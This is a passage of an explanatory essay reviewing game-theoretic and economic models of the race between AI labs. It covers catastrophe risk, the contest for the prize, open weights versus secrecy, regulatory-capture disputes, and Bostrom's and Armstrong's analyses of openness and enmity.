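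V is high when labs are rushing and falls as they slow down, so in each case they slow until V reaches the required level. The racing labs stop slowing at once, with half of their computing power in capability research. They finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6%. It cuts capability research's share of computing power to 0.06%, but computing power doubles every six months in the model, so the labs end with nearly 3,000 times as much as they started with. If the rule can delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the probability falls only to 47%.

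### How much the contest explains

Racing labs depart from the common rule for two reasons. They compete for the prize, and each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds, which is an externality. Gan removes these two causes one at a time.

| Forces present | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| Externality only (speed doesn't affect who wins) | 0.33% | 12% |
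| Contest only (each lab counts all the danger it adds) | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including its better odds of the prize. A policy that weakened either force would therefore lower the probability substantially even if the other remained.

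If only one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research shares from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. A promise by all three to keep that pace wouldn't last, because each could gain by speeding up again. In Gan's model, immediate publication of all capability findings would slow the labs to the common pace, but safety audits wouldn't remove their incentive to speed up.

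More labs make the race faster, and the modelled probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, each may race less hard as the number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. When the market is large enough, the firms in their model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level abilities, even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

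Unlike the companies in Tsoy's model, the labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. Gan leaves this income out to isolate the incentive to go fast. The labs therefore can't lose sales by releasing unreliable models, so the model excludes the reward for reliability that supporters of the profit motive rely on.

### What follows if Gan's inputs are wrong

Gan assumed the speed of the race and the probability of catastrophe, taking the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability research, and chose the κ that would make them do so. At that research share, V is 8.3% a month. Discounting and the externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of it, so he attributes the rest to the contest. If labs race because their leaders are overconfident,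 the same calculation would still give the prize as the cause.

The result changes most when the takeoff is assumed to be less dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a racing lab requires a hazard reduction of 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's figure instead of 33 times. The common rule then lowers the probability by 21 points, to about 4%. The contest accounts for 69% of this difference if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, an average of 44%. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, labs in the model would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a prize, so a contest is no longer needed to explain the race. Surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5% to 10%, but Gan argues that the probability for a full-speed race should be higher because such estimates also cover slower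 futures.

If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on a 50% research share. With κ kept at 0.075, they race at the maximum share of 95%. The main conclusions hold if takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months. The common rule then stretches it to 84 months, and the contest explains 69% of the gap on average.

The case for delay also depends on safety research working. If researchers learned nothing useful about safety in the extra time, each month of delay would only lengthen people's exposure to dangerous models. V would then be negative at every research share, and even the common rule wouldn't slow the labs. Someone who thinks researchers can learn little about the safety of future models before those models exist should give Gan's 69 months little weight.

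Even with the right inputs, 69 months would be the best pace for the labs but may not be the best for everyone else, because the common rule maximises the value of the companies. It leaves out the lives that would be lost in a catastrophe, which are a reason to go more slowly, and the benefits of better AI to its users, which are a reason to go faster.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a small race for money. Their main analysis covers 338 of the 471 people they recruited online. The average age of these 338 was 28, and 44% were South African. Each participant played a technology company competing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which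 moved them forward one and a half.

Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Against a safe rival, a player received 2.4 units for choosing unsafe development and 1 for choosing safe development. Against an unsafe rival, the payoffs were 2 and 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

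A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

This created a collective action problem in the two groups where the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always choose safe get 59 units each, while two who always choose unsafe can expect about 27 each at 60% and only 7 at 90%. But one unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always chooses safe. The 10% group did not have this problem, because two players who always choose unsafe can expect 61 units each.

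From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The results supported neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations), and participants who had taken bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose the unsafe option. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant.

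They then explored the data for other patterns. The clearest was that if the rival had just chosen unsafe, a participant's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. At the lower end, this would turn a 50% chance into 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step a participant was behind multiplied the odds of choosing unsafe by about 1.34, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. The result is barely significant in the fullest analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant when the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the estimates go in the opposite direction, with those further ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again.

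Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the main worry about AI labs is harm to other people. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the game. At most, the experiment supports one step in Askell and colleagues' argument, that a company may cut safety because it has seen a rival do so.

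### Whether shared danger can slow a race

Rivals may also hold back because they fear the same disaster. Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem between two players, like the first set of payoffs in the example above, where *c* is 12. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the online forum LessWrong, argues that enough danger turns the race into a different game.

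Suppose that winning the race is worth W, that an AI catastrophe costs D, and that the winner's AI causes one with probability q. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets zero. A side that builds it while the other holds back can expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is worse than zero when

q > W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, restraint makes sense only when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, like the example with *c* at 8. Each side wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will, and to build otherwise. An agreement wouldn't need penalties, but each side would need a reliable way to check on the other. Dung (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*, mainly about states, arguing that racing is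 in nobody's interest because it greatly increases the danger and may not give the winner lasting dominance.

The size of D depends on whose losses count. The head of a lab would die along with everyone else if AI killed all humans, so for that person D is enormous. A company that cares only about profit can lose no more than it is worth, and winning might multiply its worth several times. Its D may therefore be smaller than its W, which would put the threshold above 50%. One reader of the essay pointed out that even the head of a lab may weigh the risk differently if he or she hopes that superhuman AI will defeat ageing.

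Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show that companies can sometimes restrain each other even if they care only about profit. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed, or the leader can wait for its rival to catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

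The outcome depends on the size of the danger. Safety knowledge advances at speed g, and the firms' top speed is set at 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the actual danger does.

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
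- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, and racing at all times no longer is.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that two level firms get from moving at top speed instead of the safe speed. If the danger is smaller than this, both do better by racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level each get 0.40 for every unit of their starting profit rate if they both pace themselves, and 0.34 if they both race. Both prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, while impatience and hidden advances make it harder.

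Gan's labs can't reach such an understanding, because each chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period and can't respond to the others. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other, and the prospect of a renewed race can help restrain them. Fudenberg and Koh's model also makes other optimistic assumptions. It has only two firms, safety knowledge advances without any investment from them, and there is a speed at which the risk is zero.

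Both firms in their model also agree about how large the danger is. If one lab thinks the danger is small, it may race when the others would prefer to wait. Askell and colleagues expected such disagreements to make cooperation harder, since cautious companies would have less reason to trust a less cautious one to hold back.

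## The case for open development

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rival firms find it harder to pace themselves if each can hide its advances from the other. Supporters of open development think such secrecy also endangers everyone else. They want developers to publish weights, code and findings so that people outside a company can check its systems, help repair them and manage without the company if they have to.

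Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, makes a version of this argument. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 2026. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, according to Fortune (2026). Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from restricting open-weight models on safety grounds. Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and American leadership, but the signatories also argue that openness may be one of the best ways to make AI safe.

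### What outsiders can do with open weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can do more than type questions and read answers, as they would on a closed model's website. They can record what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. They do not need a company's approval for the project, and no company can cut off their access because it dislikes the results.

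The signatories compare this with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many teams working on an open model will find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that attackers already use advanced AI, so the people who defend computer networks need models that are about as capable.

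The comparison with software is imperfect. Programmers can find mistakes by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so researchers find most faults by experiment. Users of an open-source program install a security fix because the hole put them at risk. But if a model's fault is that it helps people make weapons, the users who most want that help will keep the old version. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Instead of a ban, they want protections that respond to real and demonstrated harms. Such protections suit harms that start small and show up early, but they would come too late for a first accident that killed millions of people.

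### Who controls the technology

The signatories also object to relying on a few companies, since a break-in or fault at one of them could affect everyone who uses its models. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model could keep using it. It could also keep its data to itself, and no supplier could raise the price or withdraw the product.

Dispersal also limits what the owners of AI can do to everyone else. If three companies controlled all the capable models, their executives would decide which uses to allow and which risks to run, and a government could put pressure on all three at once. Open weights make such control harder. They help less with the next generation of models, because someone who can download a model still can't afford the billions of dollars needed to train a better one. They also make criminals as independent of the companies as hospitals are. How much safety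 dispersal brings therefore depends partly on whether the greater danger comes from a few powerful organisations or from the worst of many small ones.

### Kantrowitz on secrecy and error

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) made a more general argument against secrecy in *The Weapon of Openness*, which was about military technology in the Cold War. He thought that in a long peacetime rivalry, a democracy gains more from doing research openly than its enemies gain from reading the results.

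Kantrowitz's main reason for favoring openness was that it helps correct mistakes that powerful people want to keep. He called these cherished errors, because someone's prestige, politics or money depends on them, and distinguished them from ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful. Suppose an AI lab has promised investors a new model in March, and its safety plan relies on a program that watches the model for signs of deception. An engineer who finds a typo in the program can simply fix it. If she finds that the whole method doesn't work, she has to convince the managers who chose it and promised the date. In an open project, an outside researcher could publish the same finding, and the managers would have to answer it. In a secret project, Kantrowitz thought, the dispute almost inevitably becomes a political battle that the stronger side wins, even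 if the arguments are put in scientific language.

Kantrowitz thought the damage from secrecy grew over time, as people saw colleagues use it to hide failures and get away with it. He believed a new organisation could resist this for a while, and that secret research succeeded in the Second World War because the recruits' standards of behaviour still discouraged such abuse. Many of the researchers who built today's frontier labs also came from a field that published most of its work. If he is right, how the labs handle bad news in their first few secretive years is a poor guide to how well they will handle it after twenty years of secrecy.

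Secrecy also spoils public debate, because officials can say that anyone who knew what they know would agree with them. *Security Classification of Information* cites needless secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s as an example of this problem.

Kantrowitz would have kept the design of a decoy warhead secret, but he wanted cheap, public research on the science behind decoys, separate from the secret programmes. His model was cryptography. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had objected to academic research on codes, partly because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that the agency expected those countries' secret experts to miss things that a handful of academics would find, and he saw no reason to think America's secret experts were any different. University researchers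 who experiment on open-weight models play a similar part in AI.

Kantrowitz's essay contains few examples and no measurements. Some secret agencies have worked for decades without an obvious decline, and most companies develop their products in private. Companies may not count against his argument, since he was concerned with work that escapes both public scrutiny and the market. His argument is therefore most persuasive for rare catastrophes, which Trout expects markets to do little to prevent. Anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly has a different objection, since Kantrowitz recommended openness partly because he thought it speeds up technology.

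### Gan's proposition about full publication

Gan finds that openness could slow AI labs down. His racing condition says that one of N labs will accept another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is how much the month reduces the hazard, r is the loss from waiting, and the last term comes from the contest for the prize. Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. The labs now share one body of knowledge, their progress depends on the average amount of research they do, and they all reach the end of the takeoff period on the same day. The condition changes in two steps.

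**Step 1: the contest disappears.** A lab that makes a discovery moves its rivals forward as far as itself. Each lab wins the prize with probability 1/N however much research it does, so the last term drops out:

V ≥ Nr

**Step 2: each lab counts the whole hazard.** A lab that waits alone lowers the industry's hazard by only V/N. When the labs share their findings, one that does less research slows everyone. If it cuts back enough to delay the common arrival by a month, the hazard falls by the full V, while its own loss is still r. It accepts the delay if

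V ≥ r

This is the condition for a rule that binds every lab. A smaller cut reduces the benefit and the loss in the same proportion, so the condition doesn't change. In Gan's main case with three labs, the hazard reduction a lab demands in exchange for a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 0.75% after the first step and 0.25% after the second. The labs slow down in their own interest, so nobody has to limit their research.

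Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal.

- Delay: if labs publish after six months, one of them can be six months ahead. With Gan's figures, that lead would raise its chance of the prize against two level rivals from 33% to 44%, so part of the contest returns.
- Private research: a lab that keeps some of its findings to itself can get ahead with them, and so has a reason to speed up again.
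- Foreign rivals: published findings also reach labs in other countries, which the model leaves out. If American labs shared only with one another, they would need some way to keep the findings at home.

An open-weight release is further still from the ideal, since it need not include any findings at all.

Partial openness might make a race faster. Labs that read most of one another's findings would waste less effort repeating experiments, as Kantrowitz's argument suggests, while the findings they held back would still give them a reason to race. Gan's model doesn't include this gain from shared work. With complete publication, the labs could offset the gain by cutting their research further, but with partial publication they might not want to. Gan also doesn't claim that labs would publish everything without outside enforcement. Each lab would be tempted to hide its best discovery, and outsiders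 would struggle to prove that it had.

### Why companies give models away

Companies also release open models because doing so is profitable. The State of AI, a news site, pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if five providers run everyone's.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, weigh the gains and losses for a developer whose model another firm adapts. Opening the model improves the developer's reputation, shifts the cost of running it to users, and makes it easier for the other firm to improve. But the developer loses fees and has to pay for documentation and a careful release. The developer gives up little by partly opening a weak model, which earns little in fees, but prefers to keep a strong model closed because it sells well without anyone else's improvements.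 Google, for example, has released less capable open models alongside its best closed ones. If this pattern holds, developers seeking profit will rarely open the models that outside researchers most need to examine.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add the prospect of a new competitor. A software company might, for example, build an assistant for hospitals on a developer's model. Openness, which here covers the information, tools and rights that the developer provides, makes the assistant cheaper to build but also makes it easier to switch to a newcomer's model later. The company's staff also learn how to get good results from the first model, which gives the company a reason to stay. The developer's most profitable strategy depends on how much that experience is worth.

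| Value of the customer's experience | Developer's fee | Openness | What the customer does when a rival appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Full | Switches |
| Medium | High | Restricted | Stays |
| High | Low | Partial, but greater than in the medium case | Stays |

A developer can release a model's weights and still charge customers to run the model for them, as Alibaba does with its open-weight Qwen models. Developers also change their release policies. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. OpenAI added open-weight models to its closed ones in August 2025. Researchers who rely on a company's open weights may therefore find that its next model is closed.

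### When rules make models less open

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation rules, which gives developers a reason to be more open. Qiu and colleagues find that a rule of this kind can fail if its definition of "open" is too strict. They place openness on a scale from 0 to 1. The law sets a threshold θ (theta), and a developer below the threshold pays a penalty p. The developer will open its model as far as the threshold only if

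p ≥ θ × (lost fees + release costs − gain in reputation − savings on running costs)

The amounts in brackets are those for a completely open model. Suppose they are $100 million, $20 million, $15 million and $5 million, which makes the total $100 million, and ignore any effect on the model's quality. If the penalty is $50 million, the developer will meet a threshold of 0.4, because doing so costs only $40 million. A stricter threshold of 0.6 would lead to less openness, because meeting it would cost $60 million and the developer would keep the model closed and pay the penalty instead. If the law demanded complete openness and set the penalty at $120 million, the developer would lose money either way and would withdraw the model.

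Subsidies can also backfire. In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer in the bottom row of the table keeps its fee low to build up the customer's experience. If the government pays part of the fee, the customer uses the model more even at a high price, and the developer may do better in the middle row. It then raises the fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open. A law that requires full openness causes a different problem. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it stops charging a low fee and charges what it can before the customer leaves. The customer may then adapt the model less than before, even though it is more open. This problem can disappear if the customer's experience is just as useful with another company's model.

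Neither model includes the harm people might do with an openly released AI system. They help predict how companies would respond to a rule on openness, but not whether the extra openness would make anyone safer.

### Whether safety warnings protect the large labs

Open-weight models threaten the business of companies that sell access to closed ones. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that the best open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Some critics suspect that the large labs emphasise danger in order to win rules that cheaper competitors can't meet. This is usually called regulatory capture, where companies gain control of the rules or officials that should restrain them.

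Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the major AI companies slow down together, admit outside evaluators to their offices and accept audits required by Congress. The columnist objects that audits are a fixed cost. A $10 million audit would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026, but all the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales. Legal liability would cost a big company more, because it grows with what the product does, and the columnist notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability. The column also notes that investors in Anthropic fund AI safety groups. It quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who accused the labs of wanting to form a cartel and said that METR, the evaluator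 Amodei had named, was not independent of Anthropic.

Other critics make a milder charge. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety, but that governments shouldn't let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called the timing suspicious, since the labs were asking for a slowdown just as Chinese open-weight models undercut their prices. She thought the labs had both safety and commercial concerns.

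The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026) that the stories about hidden commercial motives were "clearly false". He first cited experts with no commercial interest in raising the alarm. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI at the risk of losing $2 million in shares. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried.

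Alexander's second argument is that the labs' leaders were worried before they had companies to protect. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race and hoped that AI organisations would cooperate to avoid one. Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Townhall's column gives this some support by citing a report that Anthropic would list a public backlash against AI among the risks to its investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that labs discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would make little sense if such talk were a publicity campaign.

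Alexander gives strong evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the danger to help their business. His evidence is weaker against von Thun's and Loke's concern, because someone who sincerely fears a disaster may still prefer the remedy that burdens his own company least. Amodei's remarks from 2017 remove part of the basis for Loke's suspicion, since they show that he wanted labs to cooperate long before cheap Chinese models appeared, but they don't explain why he asked for audits but not liability.

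Townhall's column shows that Anthropic has a conflict of interest, but not that its warnings are wrong or insincere. Some facts fit the charge poorly. If only the leading closed labs slowed down, open models would catch up sooner, so a slowdown protects those labs only if it also holds back their competitors. OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights, even though it had warned US officials about Chinese open-weight models. A rule covering only the largest models would spare most start-ups, although it would still burden a company that trained such a model and gave it away.

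## The case for sharing safety work and withholding capabilities

In the case Gan considers, labs slow down because they publish every capability finding immediately. Bostrom had considered a more ordinary case, in which labs become somewhat more open but keep competing. He concluded that they should share their methods for keeping AI safe and be open about their goals. He was wary of openness about code and science because it could help rivals catch up just as AI becomes dangerous.

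He judged each kind of openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to build an AI system that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever holds such a system uses it for the common good.

### Why a lead matters

If every lab has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. The leader may then be unable to pause. Suppose a control method works only on a finished system and takes six months to build and test. A lab that is a year ahead can spend the six months and still be first, but a lab that is one month ahead would lose its lead to a less careful lab. The leader may also be unable to use a safe system that performs worse, for example one that runs a hundred times slower. And the more labs there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will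 go ahead without safeguards.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* supports part of this argument. In its model of competition between states, when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a leader that withheld all its discoveries couldn't use them to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

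Bostrom accepted that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, which was one of OpenAI's founding aims. But he thought openness could help such a group if the last obstacle were a missing idea rather than a shortage of computing power, since the group could read everyone else's work and add that idea. To those who hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check, he replied that systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

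He also thought the answer depended on timing. Findings made many years before AI becomes dangerous will probably have spread by then even if a lab keeps them secret, so secrecy gains little. A lab could therefore start by publishing openly and become more secretive later, as OpenAI did. But if a lab may stop publishing at any time, its rivals can't rely on it to share the benefits of advanced AI with them.

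### Safety methods and goals

A lab that overestimates its model's abilities soon finds out, because the model fails tests, but it can wrongly believe for much longer that the model is safe. Bostrom inferred that outsiders might contribute more to safety research than to capability research, because they don't share the lab's optimism. They may also have less to gain from making the system powerful. He wrote that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't make labs much more open about other things.

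One objection to sharing safety work is that a safer technology may tempt more people to use it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that selfish developers would accept larger risks than is reasonable for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. A lab that would wait if the chance of catastrophe were 20% might go ahead at 5%.

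The same thing can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the example with limits of 0.5 and 1, two firms can hold each other to a safe pace when the hazard of running ahead of safety knowledge is 0.9. If a technique cut the hazard to 0.4, below the lower limit, both firms would race and face that hazard, where before they could have faced none. Research that speeds up the growth of safety knowledge doesn't carry this risk.

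Openness about goals also helps, because rivals who expect to benefit from a lab's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. Bostrom suggested that labs could also hold shares in one another. Google now owns shares in Anthropic, bought in a private sale, but with only a minority stake it still has plenty of reasons to want its own models to win.

### Whose welfare counts

Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, whether one cares mainly about people alive today or equally about future generations. His view of openness about code and science depended on which of these two positions one takes.

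Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, and he thought superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might greatly extend people's lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that more openness would bring it a year sooner but raise the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point. If superintelligence ended nearly all deaths, its earlier arrival would save almost 1% of the people now alive, while the added extinction risk would kill 0.5% in expectation. Someone who counted only existing people would therefore favor more openness, but someone who gave future generations equal weight would oppose it, because extinction would eliminate a long future that a year's delay would barely shorten.

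A close race also looks better to someone who considers only the interests of people alive today. It makes the benefits more likely to be widely shared, and a person gains far more from getting some share of enormous wealth than from increasing that share.

Bostrom (2026) returned to this point of view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and found that existing people should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A lab with a rival close behind might be unable to pause, so even existing people have something to lose from a tight race. He said in the introduction that he had left out the view that gives priority to preventing extinction, and that a complete answer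 would have to consider other factors.

### A race between two labs

The worry about close races has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described each competitor with these quantities:

- Capability, c, is how good the lab is at building AI.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the lab's AI works without causing a disaster.
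- The lab's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The lab with the highest score wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.
- Enmity, e, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a lab minds losing. Its own success is worth 1 to it, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose two labs have capabilities of 1 and 0.8, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be 0, and the rival could win with a safety level just below 0.8. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until the rival would rather lose than win with an even more dangerous system.

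Let Δ (delta) be the gap in capability, here 0.2. To beat a leader whose safety is s, the rival has to go below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The rival gives up if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, so s = Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. Here s = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. The rival could win only by cutting its safety below 0.05, which would make winning worth less than 0.05 to it. Losing is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the rival has nothing to gain from the cut.

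The table applies this reasoning to different kinds of openness. The last two rows extend the original model with a technique that halves the capability lost in reaching a given level of safety.

| Case | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.25 | 75% |
| The leader publishes code, and the rival's capability rises to 0.9 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| The labs agree on goals, and enmity falls to 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
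| Both labs get the safety technique | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only the leader gets the safety technique | 0.67 | 33% |

The second, third and fourth rows fit Bostrom's conclusions, but the last row is harder to reconcile with them. If the leader invented the technique, sharing it would raise the chance of disaster from 33% to 50%, because the rival could use the time it saved to go faster. Sharing is clearly good in this example only if the technique comes from outside and would otherwise reach neither lab.

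That result depends on the assumption that the more capable lab always wins, which makes the rival's own precautions irrelevant. If the rival might win by luck, or if its tests could cause a disaster before anyone wins, the leader has a good reason to help make the rival safer.

Labs could also reduce enmity by sharing the winnings. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the labs valued the donations as highly as their own profits, a promise to give away half would halve their enmity, as in the third row. If they valued the donations half as highly, they would have to give away two thirds for the same effect. Bova and colleagues found that labs often gain by joining such an agreement and have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. But they assumed the winner would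 keep its promise.

### How knowledge of a rival's progress can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when labs know less about one another. Suppose two labs' capabilities are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* then give these average chances of disaster:

| What each lab knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
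| Neither lab's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 12% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 10% |

A lab that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. But a weak lab wins only if its rival is weaker still, so most winners are fairly careful. When labs also know each other's capabilities, they take large risks whenever those capabilities are close, even if both labs are strong. More competitors make a close race more likely. With five labs, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge, the chance of disaster rises from 42% to 67%.

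The right-hand column shows an exception to the paper abstract's warning about information. When enmity is low, a modest lead is enough for complete safety, and a lab that knows it has such a lead can stop worrying about being overtaken.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a larger exception by letting luck affect who wins. They wrote about states developing military technology, but they used a generalised version of the same model. A state's chance of beating its rival is

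1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity. The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive a lead is. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. If leads are less decisive than that, public knowledge makes the race safer, because a state gains less by cutting safety when it sees a rival close behind.

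Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that its rival had been closer to reaching space than it had thought, and hurried its own delayed satellite programme. Secrecy encouraged the race to build long-range missiles. Soviet leaders boasted about their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since many other things influenced both governments.

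### How secrecy can undo restraint

Fudenberg and Koh contradict the warning in *Racing to the Precipice*. In one version of their model, each firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed delay and keeps them hidden until then. Two firms start level and advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If one secretly speeds up, the other finds out when the delay ends and starts to race, but by then the first firm has a lasting lead.

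With the same limits of 0.5 and 1, and a constant hazard of 0.9 for running ahead of safety knowledge, each firm gets 0.40 by keeping to the safe pace. A firm that cheats gets only 0.34 if its rival finds out at once, but nearly 0.42 if its rival doesn't find out for a very long time. Cheating becomes the better choice when it stays secret for about 0.6 units of time, where one unit is the time a firm at top speed needs to gain one unit of capability. By then the cheating firm leads by about 0.3 units of capability. The delay in detection matters only when the hazard lies between the two limits. When the hazard is above both, the firms can keep to the safe pace however long detection takes.

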